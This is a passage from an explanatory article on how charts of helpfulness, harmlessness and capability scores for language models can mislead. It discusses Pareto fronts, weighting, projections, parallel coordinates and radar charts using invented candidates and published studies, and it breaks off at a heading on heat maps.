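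M is therefore an unsupported point, meaning it is on the front but no choice of weights makes it the winner. It always loses by at least two points, even though only M and the dominated D score at least 60 on every objective.

A slightly better M could win but would still be easy to miss. If it scored 71 on all three measures, it would win outright only when all three weights were above 0.3. A developer who tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.1 would never see it win outright, because the closest combinations, such as 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, would give a tie.

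A developer who uses weights to choose among finished models will reject a candidate like M. If the weights are used in training instead, M may never be produced, and readers of the chart can't tell that it is missing. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* acknowledges that sweeping the weights may fail to find solutions where the front curves inwards. Its method, RACO, doesn't fully avoid this problem, because its adjustments change the route that training takes but it still settles where the weighted loss levels off.

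The invented example simplifies what happens in training. In training, the weights multiply the losses, whereas the chart shows test scores. A front that curves inwards when plotted as test scores may curve outwards when plotted as losses, so an inward curve on the chart doesn't prove that the weights missed something.

Developers can instead maximise one objective while requiring the others to stay above a limit, which can find points that no weighting of the objectives would select. Safe RLHF, one of the methods Li and colleagues tested, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. It raised Mistral-7B's helpfulness score from 2.33 to 5.02 but its harmlessness score only from 1.78 to 1.83. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was already close to meeting the limit, so training put little pressure on it to become safer. With a method like this, the frontier depends on where the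 developer sets the limit.

### What a line between two points claims

Researchers often join the points on a frontier, and the type of line affects what the chart implies. A staircase has only horizontal and vertical steps, with a measured model at each outer corner. For any position on or under it, some measured model is at least as good on both objectives. It implies nothing about untested models. A straight line between two points suggests that the trade-offs in between are available too.

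With three objectives, the equivalent of a straight line is a flat surface. The flat surface through P, Q and R would include the point (70, 70, 70) and put M slightly behind the frontier. M would look dominated, although none of the five candidates scores 70 on all three objectives.

The developer could reach that point on average by sending each request at random to P, Q or R. Suppose the scores are percentages and harmlessness is the share of harmful requests refused. The mixture would then refuse 70% of harmful requests on a single try, compared with 68% for M. But each request would still be subject to the weaknesses of whichever model it happened to reach. One third would go to Q, which refuses only 50% of harmful requests, and one third to P, which has a capability score of 50.

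Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose Q would answer a certain harmful request but P and R would refuse it. Someone who sent it five times would have a chance of 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%, of reaching Q at least once. With enough tries, that person could get an answer to every request that any of the three models would answer, which is at least half of all harmful requests. If M responds the same way every time, it would still refuse 68% of them.

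A system that sent risky requests to P and programming tasks to Q might do better than a random mixture, but the developer would have to test it as a new candidate.

If the axes are Elo scores, a straight line between two models doesn't even give the correct average for a mixture of them, because Elo ratings don't rise in proportion to win rates. For example, models rated 0 and 400 win 50% and about 91% of comparisons against an opponent rated 0. An even mixture of the two wins about 70%, which corresponds to a rating of about 151, while the midpoint of the line is 200.

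A straight line between two models can also make the limit look closer than it is. Li and colleagues trained one version of Mistral-7B only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness. The first scored 9.52 on helpfulness and −11.77 on harmlessness, and the second scored −7.21 and 13.05. The midpoint of a line between them is about 1.2 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness. Even before this training, the model scored higher than that on both, with 2.33 and 1.78, and their best balanced model scored 7.48 and 7.92. A chart with only the two extremes and a line between them would have greatly exaggerated the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

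### A trade-off that training didn't escape

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that models mostly failed to learn good strategies that were available in the training data. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one model acts as an agent, a second simulates the agent's tools, and a third scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness.

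Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out unsafely. In one, a user asks the agent to give a patient a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. This scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the model asked for the dose instead, and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. An agent that finds the missing information with its tools and then acts can typically score 3 on both.

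To create training data, Plaut ran 27 models on every task, producing 3,888 records of agents at work. He paired records of the same task whose scores differed by at least two points, then used DPO to teach four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B) to prefer the higher-scoring one. He trained them on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on each followed by the other, and on the average of the two scores. He used half of the tasks for training and half for testing. Two models served as evaluators, and each scored only agents trained on the other's ratings, so that an agent couldn't succeed by learning one evaluator's quirks.

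These results are for Phi 4 at the stronger of two training settings, averaged over both evaluators. The scores for GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training data, cover all 144 tasks.

| Model and training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4, original | 2.44 | 1.54 |
| Phi 4, helpfulness only | 2.55 | 1.55 |
| Phi 4, safety only | 1.66 | 2.66 |
| Phi 4, safety then helpfulness | 1.98 | 2.39 |
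| Phi 4, helpfulness then safety | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| Phi 4, both together | 1.90 | 2.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.54 | 2.35 |

Across all four models and all kinds of training, changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a downward-sloping straight line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both objectives together only produced another point near the line. GPT-5.1 was well away from the line, about as helpful as the original Phi 4 and much safer.

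The tasks therefore allow better results than the line suggests. The line looks like a limit of the training method, but Plaut leaves the cause open. It could be DPO, too little data or some deeper interaction between safety and helpfulness. He had between about 2,100 and 3,600 pairs for training on both objectives together, compared with more than 10,000 for either one alone. GPT-5.1 may also have abilities that the four smaller models lack, so its scores don't prove that those models could have matched it.

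Some results suggest the plotted models could have come closer. At the weaker training setting, one group of Phi 4 models, trained first on helpfulness and then on safety, improved on both according to the evaluator GPT-5 mini. Helpfulness rose from 2.20 to 2.30 and safety from 1.30 to 2.02, not far below the 2.48 and 2.19 that GPT-5.1 received from the same evaluator. The corresponding models trained on GPT-5 mini's ratings lost a lot of helpfulness according to the other evaluator, Qwen 3 32B, so averaging the two results hides the first group's improvement.

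Plaut's main question was whether safety training survives later training on helpfulness. He measured the share of the safety gain that remained:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

For Phi 4, the share of the helpfulness gain that survived is (2.39 − 1.55) / (2.66 − 1.55), or about 76%. The average over the four models was 84% at both training settings. In the opposite order, only 11% of the gain survived at one setting and 4% at the other.

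High persistence could mean that safe habits are hard to remove, or that the helpfulness training was weak. Plaut doubts the second explanation but hasn't ruled it out. The results for Llama 3.1 8B give it some support, because training the model only on helpfulness made it less helpful according to both evaluators. Stronger helpfulness training might have pushed the frontier outwards, or it might have removed more of the safety gain.

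The order of training can also affect the frontier. At the stronger setting, Llama models trained on safety and then helpfulness averaged 1.20 for helpfulness and 2.39 for safety. With the order reversed, they averaged 1.03 and 2.08. A developer who had tried only the second order would not have known that the other order gave better results on both measures.

### Claims to have moved the frontier

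If the plotted line is often a limit of the method, a better method should be able to move it. *Constitutional AI* made this kind of claim when it reported less harmful models at a given level of helpfulness. A convincing test would start both the old and new methods from the same model, vary the weights on the training objectives, and score the results with a judge that wasn't used in training. The new frontier should then dominate the old one over a wide range, because a single new point may only be a different trade-off.

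*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* attributes the ceiling to prompts that have only one purpose. Few answers to a purely harmful request can be both safe and helpful, particularly because the researchers instructed their helpfulness judge to ignore whether an answer was dangerous. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 left the trained model's helpfulness at about 54%. Their method, MORA, therefore combines a harmful request with a harmless one, so that the best answer refuses the harmful part and helps with the rest. They generated several versions of each combined prompt, sampled eight answers to each, and trained on pairs that matched a safe, helpful answer with an unsafe, unhelpful one.

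When the researchers trained for both objectives at once, MORA's model gave harmless answers to 96.5% of a set of harmful requests and won 79.1% of helpfulness comparisons. The most harmless rival scored 95.0% and 69.1%, and the most helpful one scored 69.4% and 75.0%. MORA's model beat every rival on both measures, which is good evidence that the rivals, as trained, were not at the limit.

The comparison is weaker evidence that MORA moved the whole frontier, because it has only one point per method. The researchers ran MODPO, the most helpful rival, only with equal weights. MODPO scored low on harmlessness, so a higher weight on harmlessness might have worked better, but it would also have needed four more points of helpfulness to match MORA.

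Another doubt is that part of MORA's lead in harmlessness could come from learning what the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 accepts. The researchers used Llama-Guard-3 both to decide which answers counted as safe when they built MORA's training data and to grade harmlessness in the test. Plaut guards against this problem by testing with a different evaluator. MORA's ten-point lead in helpfulness over the most harmless rival is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on Llama-Guard-3.

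Another approach changes how a model reasons before it answers. In training, the model explores how it could respond harmfully and then has to give a safe answer, which is meant to help it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. If this works, it would improve the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, because the model could refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones. But a model that refuses less often doesn't necessarily give better answers, so a chart that measures helpfulness by answer quality might show little change.

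## What does a two-axis chart hide when there are three objectives?

A two-axis chart leaves out one of the three objectives, so a model that does better on that objective looks worse than it is. The chart in *Constitutional AI*, for example, plots only helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that scores lower than another on both might still be better at programming.

### The five candidates in three charts

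Three objectives make three pairs, so a developer can draw three two-axis charts. A scatter-plot matrix arranges them in a grid. These are the positions of the five invented candidates, as (horizontal, vertical):

| Chart | P | Q | R | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | (80, 80) | (80, 50) | (50, 80) | (68, 68) | (65, 65) |
| Helpfulness, capability | (80, 50) | (80, 80) | (50, 80) | (68, 68) | (65, 65) |
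| Harmlessness, capability | (80, 50) | (50, 80) | (80, 80) | (68, 68) | (65, 65) |

No other candidate beats P on helpfulness or harmlessness, but P has the lowest capability of the five. Someone who saw only the chart of helpfulness and harmlessness would think that there was no trade-off and that the developer should release P. Q is in the best corner when the axes are helpfulness and capability, and R is when they are harmlessness and capability.

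M looks dominated in every chart, by P in the first, Q in the second and R in the third. Each of these rivals scores only 50 on the objective that its chart leaves out, so none of them dominates M. D is just below and to the left of M in every chart. It looks dominated by the same rivals, and it really is dominated, by M. A developer who discarded every candidate that never reached the front of a chart would discard both D and M, though M is the only candidate on the three-objective front that scores at least 60 on everything.

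The three charts differ only in their labels, which let a reader work out the true front. One candidate dominates another only if it is level or ahead on both axes of every chart and strictly ahead on at least one axis. P is above and to the right of M in the first chart but below M in the second, so it doesn't dominate M. M is above and to the right of D in all three, so it dominates D. Any two of the charts would be enough, since together they cover all three objectives.

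A matrix of two-axis charts, one for each pair of objectives, becomes laborious to read as objectives are added. For m objectives it has m(m − 1)/2 charts, which makes 10 for five objectives and 45 for ten. Gao, Nie and Li (2019), in *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation*, consider such a matrix too cluttered to show dominance or the front's shape well overall. Filipič and Tušar also judge that the matrix fails to preserve dominance, but they demonstrate this on four-objective fronts of 500 solutions, which are too many to follow by name, whereas a developer with five candidates can follow each one from chart to chart.

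### What dropping an axis can change

A chart shows false dominance when one candidate appears to dominate another but doesn't once every objective is counted. Dropping an axis can create false dominance, but it can hide true dominance only by turning it into a tie. If x is at least as good as y on all three objectives, it is also at least as good on any two of them, and its lead disappears only if it was entirely on the missing axis. For example, P would dominate a candidate that scored 80, 80 and 45, but the two would share a point on the chart of helpfulness and harmlessness.

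So a candidate must be on the full front if it is on the front of a two-axis chart and no other candidate shares its point. For instance, one chart is enough to confirm that P is on the full front. But no single two-axis chart can show that a candidate is off the full front, because the candidate might score higher on the missing objective than every candidate that beats it on the chart.

False dominance is common. If two candidates trade off against each other and don't tie on any objective, one leads on two objectives and the other leads on the third. The chart of the two objectives on which the same candidate leads shows false dominance, while the other two charts show the trade-off. Ties make this worse. In the five-candidate example, every chart shows five cases of dominance, four of them false.

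Adding objectives can remove dominance, as Brockhoff and Zitzler (2007) note. The table of five candidates is also a projection if the developer cares about a fourth quality. For example, if the developer also wanted low sycophancy, and D were less sycophantic than M, M would no longer dominate D.

A developer can sometimes drop an objective without losing much, for example if the helpfulness and capability scores rank the candidates in the same order. *Objective reduction in evolutionary multiobjective optimization* (2009) presents algorithms that reduce the number of objectives while keeping as much of the dominance structure as possible. In the five-candidate example, however, dropping any one objective creates four false dominances.

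### Why better axes don't solve the problem

Köppen and Yoshida (2007), in *Visualization of Pareto-Sets in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, showed that in general no mapping to fewer dimensions preserves dominance. Even if a chart's two axes are new coordinates calculated from all three scores, it generally can't place one candidate above and to the right of another exactly when the first dominates the second.

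It is possible for the five candidates. Put P at (1, 5), Q at (2, 4), D at (3, 2), M at (4, 3) and R at (5, 1). M is above and to the right of D, and no other pair shows dominance. Six models are the fewest for which it can be impossible. These six are also invented:

| Model (invented) | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Capability | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 60 | 20 | 20 | b2, b3 |
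| a2 | 20 | 60 | 20 | b1, b3 |
| a3 | 20 | 20 | 60 | b1, b2 |
| b1 | 40 | 80 | 80 | none |
| b2 | 80 | 40 | 80 | none |
| b3 | 80 | 80 | 40 | none |

Each a is worse than two of the b's, but beats the b with the same number on one objective. For example, a1 beats b1 on helpfulness, 60 to 40.

Suppose a two-axis chart showed all of this correctly. Since b1 doesn't dominate a1, and the two can't share a point, a1 must be ahead of b1 on at least one axis. If they did share a point, b2, which dominates a1, would appear to dominate b1 as well. Likewise, a2 must be ahead of b2 on some axis, and a3 ahead of b3.

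That makes three pairs but only two axes, so at least two pairs must use the same axis. Say they are pairs 1 and 2, and write x for a model's position on that axis. Then x(a1) > x(b1) and x(a2) > x(b2). The chart must also show that b1 dominates a2 and that b2 dominates a1, so x(b1) ≥ x(a2) and x(b2) ≥ x(a1). Together these give

x(a1) > x(b1) ≥ x(a2) > x(b2) ≥ x(a1),

which would put a1 ahead of itself. The same contradiction follows for any other two pairs, so no such chart exists.

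The proof holds for any choice of coordinates, including weighted sums, the output of a neural network or positions picked by hand. The contradiction doesn't arise with the original three objectives because each pair has its own axis: helpfulness for pair 1, harmlessness for pair 2 and capability for pair 3.

Mathematicians call the number of axes needed the order dimension. It is the smallest number of rankings for which one item dominates another exactly when it is higher in every ranking. The order dimension is two for the five-candidate example and three for the six models. The six models are a standard example, and the same pattern with n numbered pairs instead of three has an order dimension of n. A three-dimensional chart therefore can't show four such pairs correctly.

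### How much false dominance is unavoidable?

Despite the impossibility result, a flat chart may be only slightly wrong. Kornaropoulos and Tollis, in *Weak Dominance Drawings for Directed Acyclic Graphs*, study a similar problem for diagrams of points joined by arrows. One point should be above and to the right of another only if a path of arrows leads to it from the other. They give three flat drawings of a diagram with the same pattern as the six models. All three keep every true dominance, but one has nine false dominances, another has three and the best has one.

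Nine is the maximum, since six models make fifteen pairs and six of those are true dominances. A chart reaches it by ranking the models in the same order on both axes. The following positions produce just one:

| Model | New horizontal position | New vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 1 |
| a2 | 1 | 4 |
| a3 | 2 | 2 |
| b1 | 3 | 6 |
| b2 | 6 | 3 |
| b3 | 5 | 5 |

The only error is that b3 appears to dominate a3. An ordinary chart of helpfulness and harmlessness would have five such errors for the same models, so calculated axes can be an improvement.

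Finding the best positions is hard for large sets. *Computing Weak Dominance Drawings with Minimum Number of Fips* (2022), where a "fip" is a falsely implied path, describes the problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method for every case. But with only six models, a developer can have a computer try every combination. There are 720 ways to rank six models on each axis, which makes 518,400 combinations for the two axes.

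A chart said to "preserve dominance" may show every true dominance and still add false ones. *Visualization and Performance Metric in Many-Objective Optimization* (2016) describes a two-dimensional polar plot as preserving the dominance relationship, but positions on such a plot can't correctly show both dominance and its absence for every set of models. Even a chart that ranked candidates on a single line by average score would always put a dominating candidate ahead, but it would also make M appear worse than P, Q and R. It is therefore more useful to know how many false dominances a chart adds.

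### Maps that keep false dominance low

Köppen and Yoshida responded to their own result by looking for a map that had as few false dominances as possible and kept models with similar scores close together. These two aims can conflict, so choosing the map is itself a multi-objective problem. They solved it with the same kind of algorithm whose results they wanted to draw.

*Visualising high-dimensional Pareto relationships in two-dimensional scatterplots* (Fieldsend and Everson, 2013) explains the method, which first places the models on the front along a curve, so that none appears to dominate another, and then places each dominated model behind those that dominate it. The order along the curve matters because anything behind two models is also behind every model between them. With the six invented models, one of the three b's has to be in the middle. The a with the same number must be behind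 the two outer b's, so it is also behind the middle one, and the chart wrongly shows the middle b dominating it.

Fieldsend and Everson's own method divides the models into layers, which they call shells. The first layer is the front. The second is the front of the models that remain after the first layer is removed, and so on. In the five-candidate example, P, Q, R and M form the first layer and D forms the second.

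The method draws each layer on its own curve. It starts by ordering the front so that neighbours compare similarly with the other models. It measures the similarity of two neighbours by counting the objectives on which both are better than a third model, both are worse or both are equal to it. The method then adds the other layers one at a time. The models already on the chart divide each new curve into segments, and every point in a segment appears to be dominated by the same models. Each new model goes in a segment where all the models that truly dominate it also appear to. If there are several, the method picks the one with the fewest models that falsely appear to dominate it.

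This preserves the layers and every true dominance. Fieldsend and Everson acknowledge that it doesn't show the shape of the front or the distances between models. M might appear right beside D or far from it, although their scores differ by only three points. They also developed a version that places models according to the average direction of the models that dominate them. That version keeps the layers but can lose true dominance.

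Such maps are most useful for following an algorithm's progress through a mixed set of good and bad solutions. They are much less useful for choosing a model, because the developer can use the table to find and remove the dominated candidates. The remaining candidates can always be drawn without false dominance by placing them in any order along a downward-sloping line. P, Q, M and R could go on such a line in any of 24 orders, and none would show how much capability the developer gives up by choosing P. Fieldsend and Everson set aside the case in which no solution dominates another.

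### Prosections

Another approach is to draw only part of the data, so that the projection has less to distort. A prosection is a projection of a section, or slice. Tušar and Filipič (2011), in *Visualizing 4D Approximation Sets of Multiobjective Optimizers with Prosections*, developed a version for drawing four objectives in three dimensions. It also reduces three objectives to two, in these steps:

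1. Choose two objectives to merge, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and imagine a chart of just those two.
2. Draw a line from the origin at an angle φ between 0° and 90°, and choose how far from the line the slice extends.
3. Ignore every candidate outside the slice.
4. Replace the two scores of each remaining candidate with its position along the line, and plot that against the objective that was not merged.

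For helpfulness f₁ and harmlessness f₂, the position along the line is

f₁ cos φ + f₂ sin φ.

The merged score is a weighted sum with positive weights, so a candidate that dominates another in the slice also dominates it on the new chart. Tušar and Filipič prove this and point out that the reverse isn't true, because one candidate may appear to dominate another on the chart when the two actually trade off against each other. A thin slice reduces this problem because its candidates have a similar balance between the two merged objectives, so one with a clearly higher merged score is usually better on both.

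At 45°, both weights are about 0.71. P, M and D are exactly on the line because each model's helpfulness equals its harmlessness. Q and R are 21 points away from the line, so they fall outside the slice, whose width would be 5 or 10 points on this scale under Tušar and Filipič's suggestions. On the new chart, P is at (113, 50), M at (96, 68) and D at (92, 65). The chart now correctly shows that M dominates D and that P dominates neither M nor D.

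But Q and R are missing, and widening the slice to include them causes a worse problem. Both total 130 on helpfulness and harmlessness and score 80 on capability, so they share the point (92, 80). One scores 50 on harmlessness and the other 80, but the merged axis hides this difference, which a developer concerned about safety needs to see. Both also appear to dominate D, although neither does.

Tušar and Filipič acknowledge that a single prosection leaves out a lot of information, and they recommend looking at several, with different pairs of objectives and different angles. For some fronts, the choice of slice also affects how the result looks. The method works best with hundreds of points, because each thin slice then contains enough of them to show the shape of the front. With five candidates, many slices would contain one point or none.

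*Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) also slices the surface of a three-objective front into two-dimensional pieces, each of which is itself a front. The slices help readers see the surface's shape, but a developer with only a few trained models doesn't have a surface to slice.

### Size, depth and colour

The impossibility result applies only to a point's position on the page. A chart can still show a third objective in another way, such as by the size of the points in a bubble chart. Gao and colleagues note that a three-dimensional chart that also varies the points' size and colour can show up to five objectives. Tušar and Filipič warn that trying to show everything at once usually makes a method harder to understand.

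A bubble chart can also make a serious weakness look minor. Suppose the axes show helpfulness and capability, and the area of each bubble shows harmlessness. Q is in the best corner, and its bubble is only 21% narrower than P's or R's, although Q scores 50 on harmlessness and they score 80. If width showed harmlessness instead, Q's bubble would be 38% narrower, but this would exaggerate the difference because P's bubble would have more than two and a half times the area of Q's. In either case, the reader notices Q's position first. The bubbles for M and D would differ by less than 5% in width and would probably overlap.

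A three-dimensional scatter plot gives each objective its own axis, but on paper or in a still image it is another projection onto two dimensions. Fieldsend and Everson write that it is "easy" to see dominance with two or three objectives, with their own quotation marks around the word. With three objectives, it depends on the viewing angle. In an isometric view, where the three axes appear at equal angles, the position on the page is

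horizontal = 0.87 × (helpfulness − harmlessness)

vertical = capability − 0.5 × (helpfulness + harmlessness)

Both are zero for M and for D, so the two models appear at the same point. A model that scored 100 on everything would also appear there, as would one that scored 0 on everything. Another angle would separate these models but make other combinations of scores coincide. Rotating the plot on a screen helps, because nearer and farther points move differently, but the reader then has to remember one view while looking at the next. Vertical lines down to the floor of the plot also help, but they clutter it.

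Colour and labels are often better. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) warns that projections can disconnect decision-makers from the original objectives, and suggests colouring the points by objective or labelling them with key information. When there are only a few candidates, the simplest solution is to print the missing score beside each point. On a chart of helpfulness and harmlessness, the labels "P, capability 50" and "M, capability 68" show that P doesn't dominate M.

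Colour can also show how the frontier changes as the developer raises the minimum capability. Filipič and Tušar describe interactive decision maps, which draw a front for two objectives at several levels of a third, with a colour for each level. For the five candidates, the axes could be helpfulness and harmlessness, with a staircase for each minimum level of capability. At a minimum of 50, the staircase has one corner, at P. At 65, P drops out, and the corners are Q, M and R, with D just inside. At 80, only Q and R remain.

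This chart puts M on a front and shows how much helpfulness and harmlessness are lost by requiring more capability. Raising the minimum capability from 50 to 65 rules out the candidate with 80 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best balanced candidate left has 68 on both. But the result depends on the minimums the designer picks. With minimums of 50, 70 and 80, M would not be on any of the staircases, because P would beat it at the lowest minimum and it would fall short of the other two.

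## Do parallel coordinates, radar charts and computed maps show more?

Parallel coordinates, radar charts and heat maps show all of a candidate's scores at once, so the reader doesn't have to guess at a missing objective. But their appearance also depends on the order of the axes and where each axis starts and ends, and the data don't determine either. Computed maps replace the scores with positions on the page, which usually makes it impossible to tell whether one candidate dominates another.

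### Parallel coordinates

A parallel-coordinates plot has a vertical axis for each objective, set side by side. Each candidate is a line that crosses every axis at the height of its score. *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* (2025) uses one to show all its objectives at once.

With the axes in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, capability, M and D are flat lines at 68 and 65. P stays at 80 on the first two axes and then falls to 50. Q falls from 80 to 50 and returns to 80, and R rises from 50 to 80 and stays there.

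One candidate dominates another if its line is never below the other's and is above it on at least one axis. M's line is above D's on every axis, so M dominates D. P's line starts above M's but ends below it, so neither dominates the other. A single plot therefore avoids the error about M that appears in all three two-axis charts.

The plot also shows conflict between objectives on adjacent axes. *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (Li, Zhen and Yao, 2017) measures this conflict by counting line crossings. Two objectives don't conflict within the set if no lines cross between their axes, and they conflict completely if every pair of lines crosses. Between helpfulness and harmlessness, Q and R cross each other and each crosses both M and D, so five of the ten pairs of candidates cross.

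The shape of the front is much harder to see. Suppose some candidates lie on a straight line in a two-axis chart, so that harmlessness = k × helpfulness + b. If the two parallel axes are one unit apart, the candidates' lines all pass through the point

horizontal position = 1 / (1 − k), height = b / (1 − k).

When harmlessness falls by one point for each point of helpfulness gained, k is −1 and the lines cross halfway between the axes. When it falls by two points, they cross a third of the way from the helpfulness axis to the harmlessness axis. Q, D and R satisfy harmlessness = 130 − helpfulness, so their lines cross halfway, at a height of 65. On a two-axis chart, readers can easily see that M lies beyond the straight line from Q to R. In parallel coordinates, the only sign of this is that M's flat line passes three points above the place where the other three cross.

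The range of the scores is easy to read, and it can reveal a bad result. Li, Zhen and Yao ran two search algorithms, NSGA-II and GrEA, on a test problem with ten objectives, where the true front is known to run from 0 to 1 on every objective and lower scores are better. GrEA's solutions had the same range as the front, but NSGA-II's reached about 3.5, so they were clearly far from it. On a second problem, the two algorithms' solutions had nearly the same range, although NSGA-II's were much further from the front by a numerical measure. A developer of language models doesn't know where the true front is, so the range shows only how widely its own candidates' scores vary.

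Li, Zhen and Yao found that parallel-coordinates plots were also a poor guide to how solutions are spread along the front. They used a problem designed so that the spacing of the solutions can be checked on a flat map. The SPEA2 algorithm spaced its solutions far more evenly than NSGA-II did, but the difference wasn't visible in the parallel-coordinates plots.

Lines become ambiguous where two candidates have the same score. P and R both score 80 on harmlessness, so in a single-colour plot a reader can't tell which line leaving that point belongs to which candidate. Their lines would look the same if one candidate scored 80 on everything and the other scored 50, 80 and 50, in which case the first would dominate the second. Li, Zhen and Yao give a similar example of two different sets with identical plots, and note that reordering the axes would distinguish the sets. Reordering doesn't help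 here, because two of P, Q and R score 80 on whichever objective is in the middle, but giving each candidate its own colour does.

### The order of the axes

In a parallel coordinates plot, the crossings between two neighbouring axes show conflicts only between those two objectives. To compare objectives further apart, the reader has to follow each line across the axes in between. With m objectives, only m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs are on neighbouring axes. That is two of the three pairs for three objectives, but only nine of the 45 for ten.

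The order of the axes in a parallel coordinates plot can change how strongly the objectives seem to conflict. Li, Zhen and Yao plotted one set of solutions to a five-objective problem twice. Neighbouring objectives seemed to conflict only weakly when the axes were in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but intensely when the order was 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

A designer can draw several plots so that every pair of axes is side by side at least once. Dividing the number of pairs by the m − 1 pairs in each plot gives m/2, so the designer needs half as many plots as there are objectives, rounded up. Three or four objectives take two plots, and ten take five. Heinrich, Stasko and Weiskopf (2012), in *The Parallel Coordinates Matrix*, give a recipe for the orders. If the developer added low sycophancy as a fourth objective, these two orders would cover all six pairs:

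- helpfulness, harmlessness, low sycophancy, capability
- harmlessness, capability, helpfulness, low sycophancy

When the number of objectives is odd, Heinrich and colleagues need one fewer plot because they repeat the first axis at the end. A single plot with axes in the order helpfulness, harmlessness, capability, helpfulness therefore shows all three pairs next to each other.

If there is room for only one plot, the designer has to choose an order for the axes. Researchers have developed more than 30 strategies for this, according to *Evaluating Reordering Strategies for Cluster Identification in Parallel Coordinates* (Blumenschein et al., 2020). Some put similar axes together, some try to avoid crossings and some start with the most important axes. Avoiding crossings makes a tidier plot, but it tends to separate the objectives that conflict, which a developer most needs to compare. Gao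 and colleagues tried reordering on several test problems. Reordering made no significant difference where all the objectives conflicted with one another, as they do in the five-candidate example. On another problem, it made a conflict between the first and tenth objectives much easier to see.

### Stretched axes and hidden lines

Designers often stretch each axis so that it runs from the lowest score in the set to the highest:

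position = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Stretching each axis to run from the worst score to the best is useful when the objectives have different units, but it makes the gap between worst and best look equally large on every axis. Suppose five candidates score between 97.0% and 97.6% on a harmlessness test and between 50 and 80 on capability. On both axes, the lowest and highest scores appear at opposite ends. If the harmlessness test has 500 requests, the difference between 97.0% and 97.6% is three answers.

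An axis from 0 to 100 can mislead in the other direction by making the two scores look almost identical. If they are the percentages of harmful requests refused, one candidate helps with 3.0% of them and the other with 2.4%. That is a fifth fewer, which could matter across millions of requests. Printing the actual lowest and highest scores at the ends of each axis at least lets the reader judge the size of the gap.

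Stretching doesn't change the order of the candidates on each axis, so it can't create or hide dominance. But it makes a candidate's position depend on the rest of the set. Adding a candidate that scored 40 on the same harmlessness test would move the one that scored 97.0 from the bottom of the axis to 99% of the way up. In the five-candidate example, Q's harmlessness of 50 would be at the bottom, where a careless reader might mistake it for zero.

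Lines can also overlap. Two candidates with identical scores look like one, and on an axis 10 centimetres tall, the lines for M and D would be only three millimetres apart. Five lines are easy enough to follow, but lines for the 60 models in the RACO experiment would be hard to tell apart. Li, Zhen and Yao suggest removing dominated solutions to make the plot clearer, which here would remove D and make M easier to see. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* recommends interactive plots that let users filter out irrelevant solutions. For example, a developer could hide every candidate that scores below 60 on any axis, which would leave only M and D.

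### Radar charts

A radar chart arranges the axes like the spokes of a wheel and joins each candidate's scores into a closed shape. Gao and colleagues describe it as equivalent to parallel coordinates with the axes in a circle. The last axis is next to the first, so with three objectives every pair of axes is adjacent. If the chart shows only outlines, dominance is visible too. D's triangle lies entirely inside M's because M dominates D, while the triangles of P and M cross because neither dominates the other.

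Many designers fill in the shapes, which makes the area look like an overall score. For m equally spaced axes and scores r₁ to rₘ, the area is

½ × sin(360°/m) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₘr₁).

The part before the last bracket is the same for every candidate, so only the sum of products affects how their areas compare. The sum for P is 80 × 80 + 80 × 50 + 50 × 80 = 14,400, and it is the same for Q and R. For M it is 3 × 68² = 13,872. M therefore has the smallest area of the four candidates on the front, although it is the only one with no score below 60.

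Between two candidates with the same total score, the formula favours the more balanced one. A candidate with 70 on everything would get 14,700, more than P. But M's scores add up to 204 and P's to 210, and M's better balance doesn't make up for the six-point difference. Area also exaggerates shortfalls. M scores 68% of the maximum on every axis, but its triangle covers only 46% of the largest possible area.

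With four or more axes, the area also depends on their order, because each score is multiplied only by its neighbours. An invented candidate scores 80 on helpfulness, 80 on harmlessness, 50 on capability and 50 on low sycophancy. With the axes in that order, the products of neighbouring scores add up to 16,900. If harmlessness and capability swap places, the total falls to 16,000. A rival that scores 64 on all four axes has a total of 16,384 in either order, so it looks worse than the first candidate in the first chart and better in the second.

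Feldman, in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, rejects filled charts because reordering the measures can reverse a ranking. Significance's *Off the radar* makes the same criticism of the outline. Only the distance of each corner from the centre comes directly from the data, and the rest of the shape also depends on the order the designer chooses. In its example, reordering the categories turned an eight-sided "hat" into something like a triangle. Readers can avoid the problem by comparing one spoke at a time, but they could do that just as well in a table.

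*Preference-Optimal Multi-Metric Weighting for Parallel Coordinate Plots* (2025) uses radar charts to help people choose weights. A program called UMAP places solutions with similar scores near each other on a flat map. The method divides the map into a grid and draws a radar chart for each square, showing the average scores of the solutions in it. The user picks a chart, and the method calculates the matching weights. This is a reasonable way to browse hundreds of solutions, but an average may not match any real solution. If P, Q and R shared a square, its chart would show 70 on every metric. Choosing weights also can't lead the user to M, because M doesn't win under any weights.

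### Heat maps

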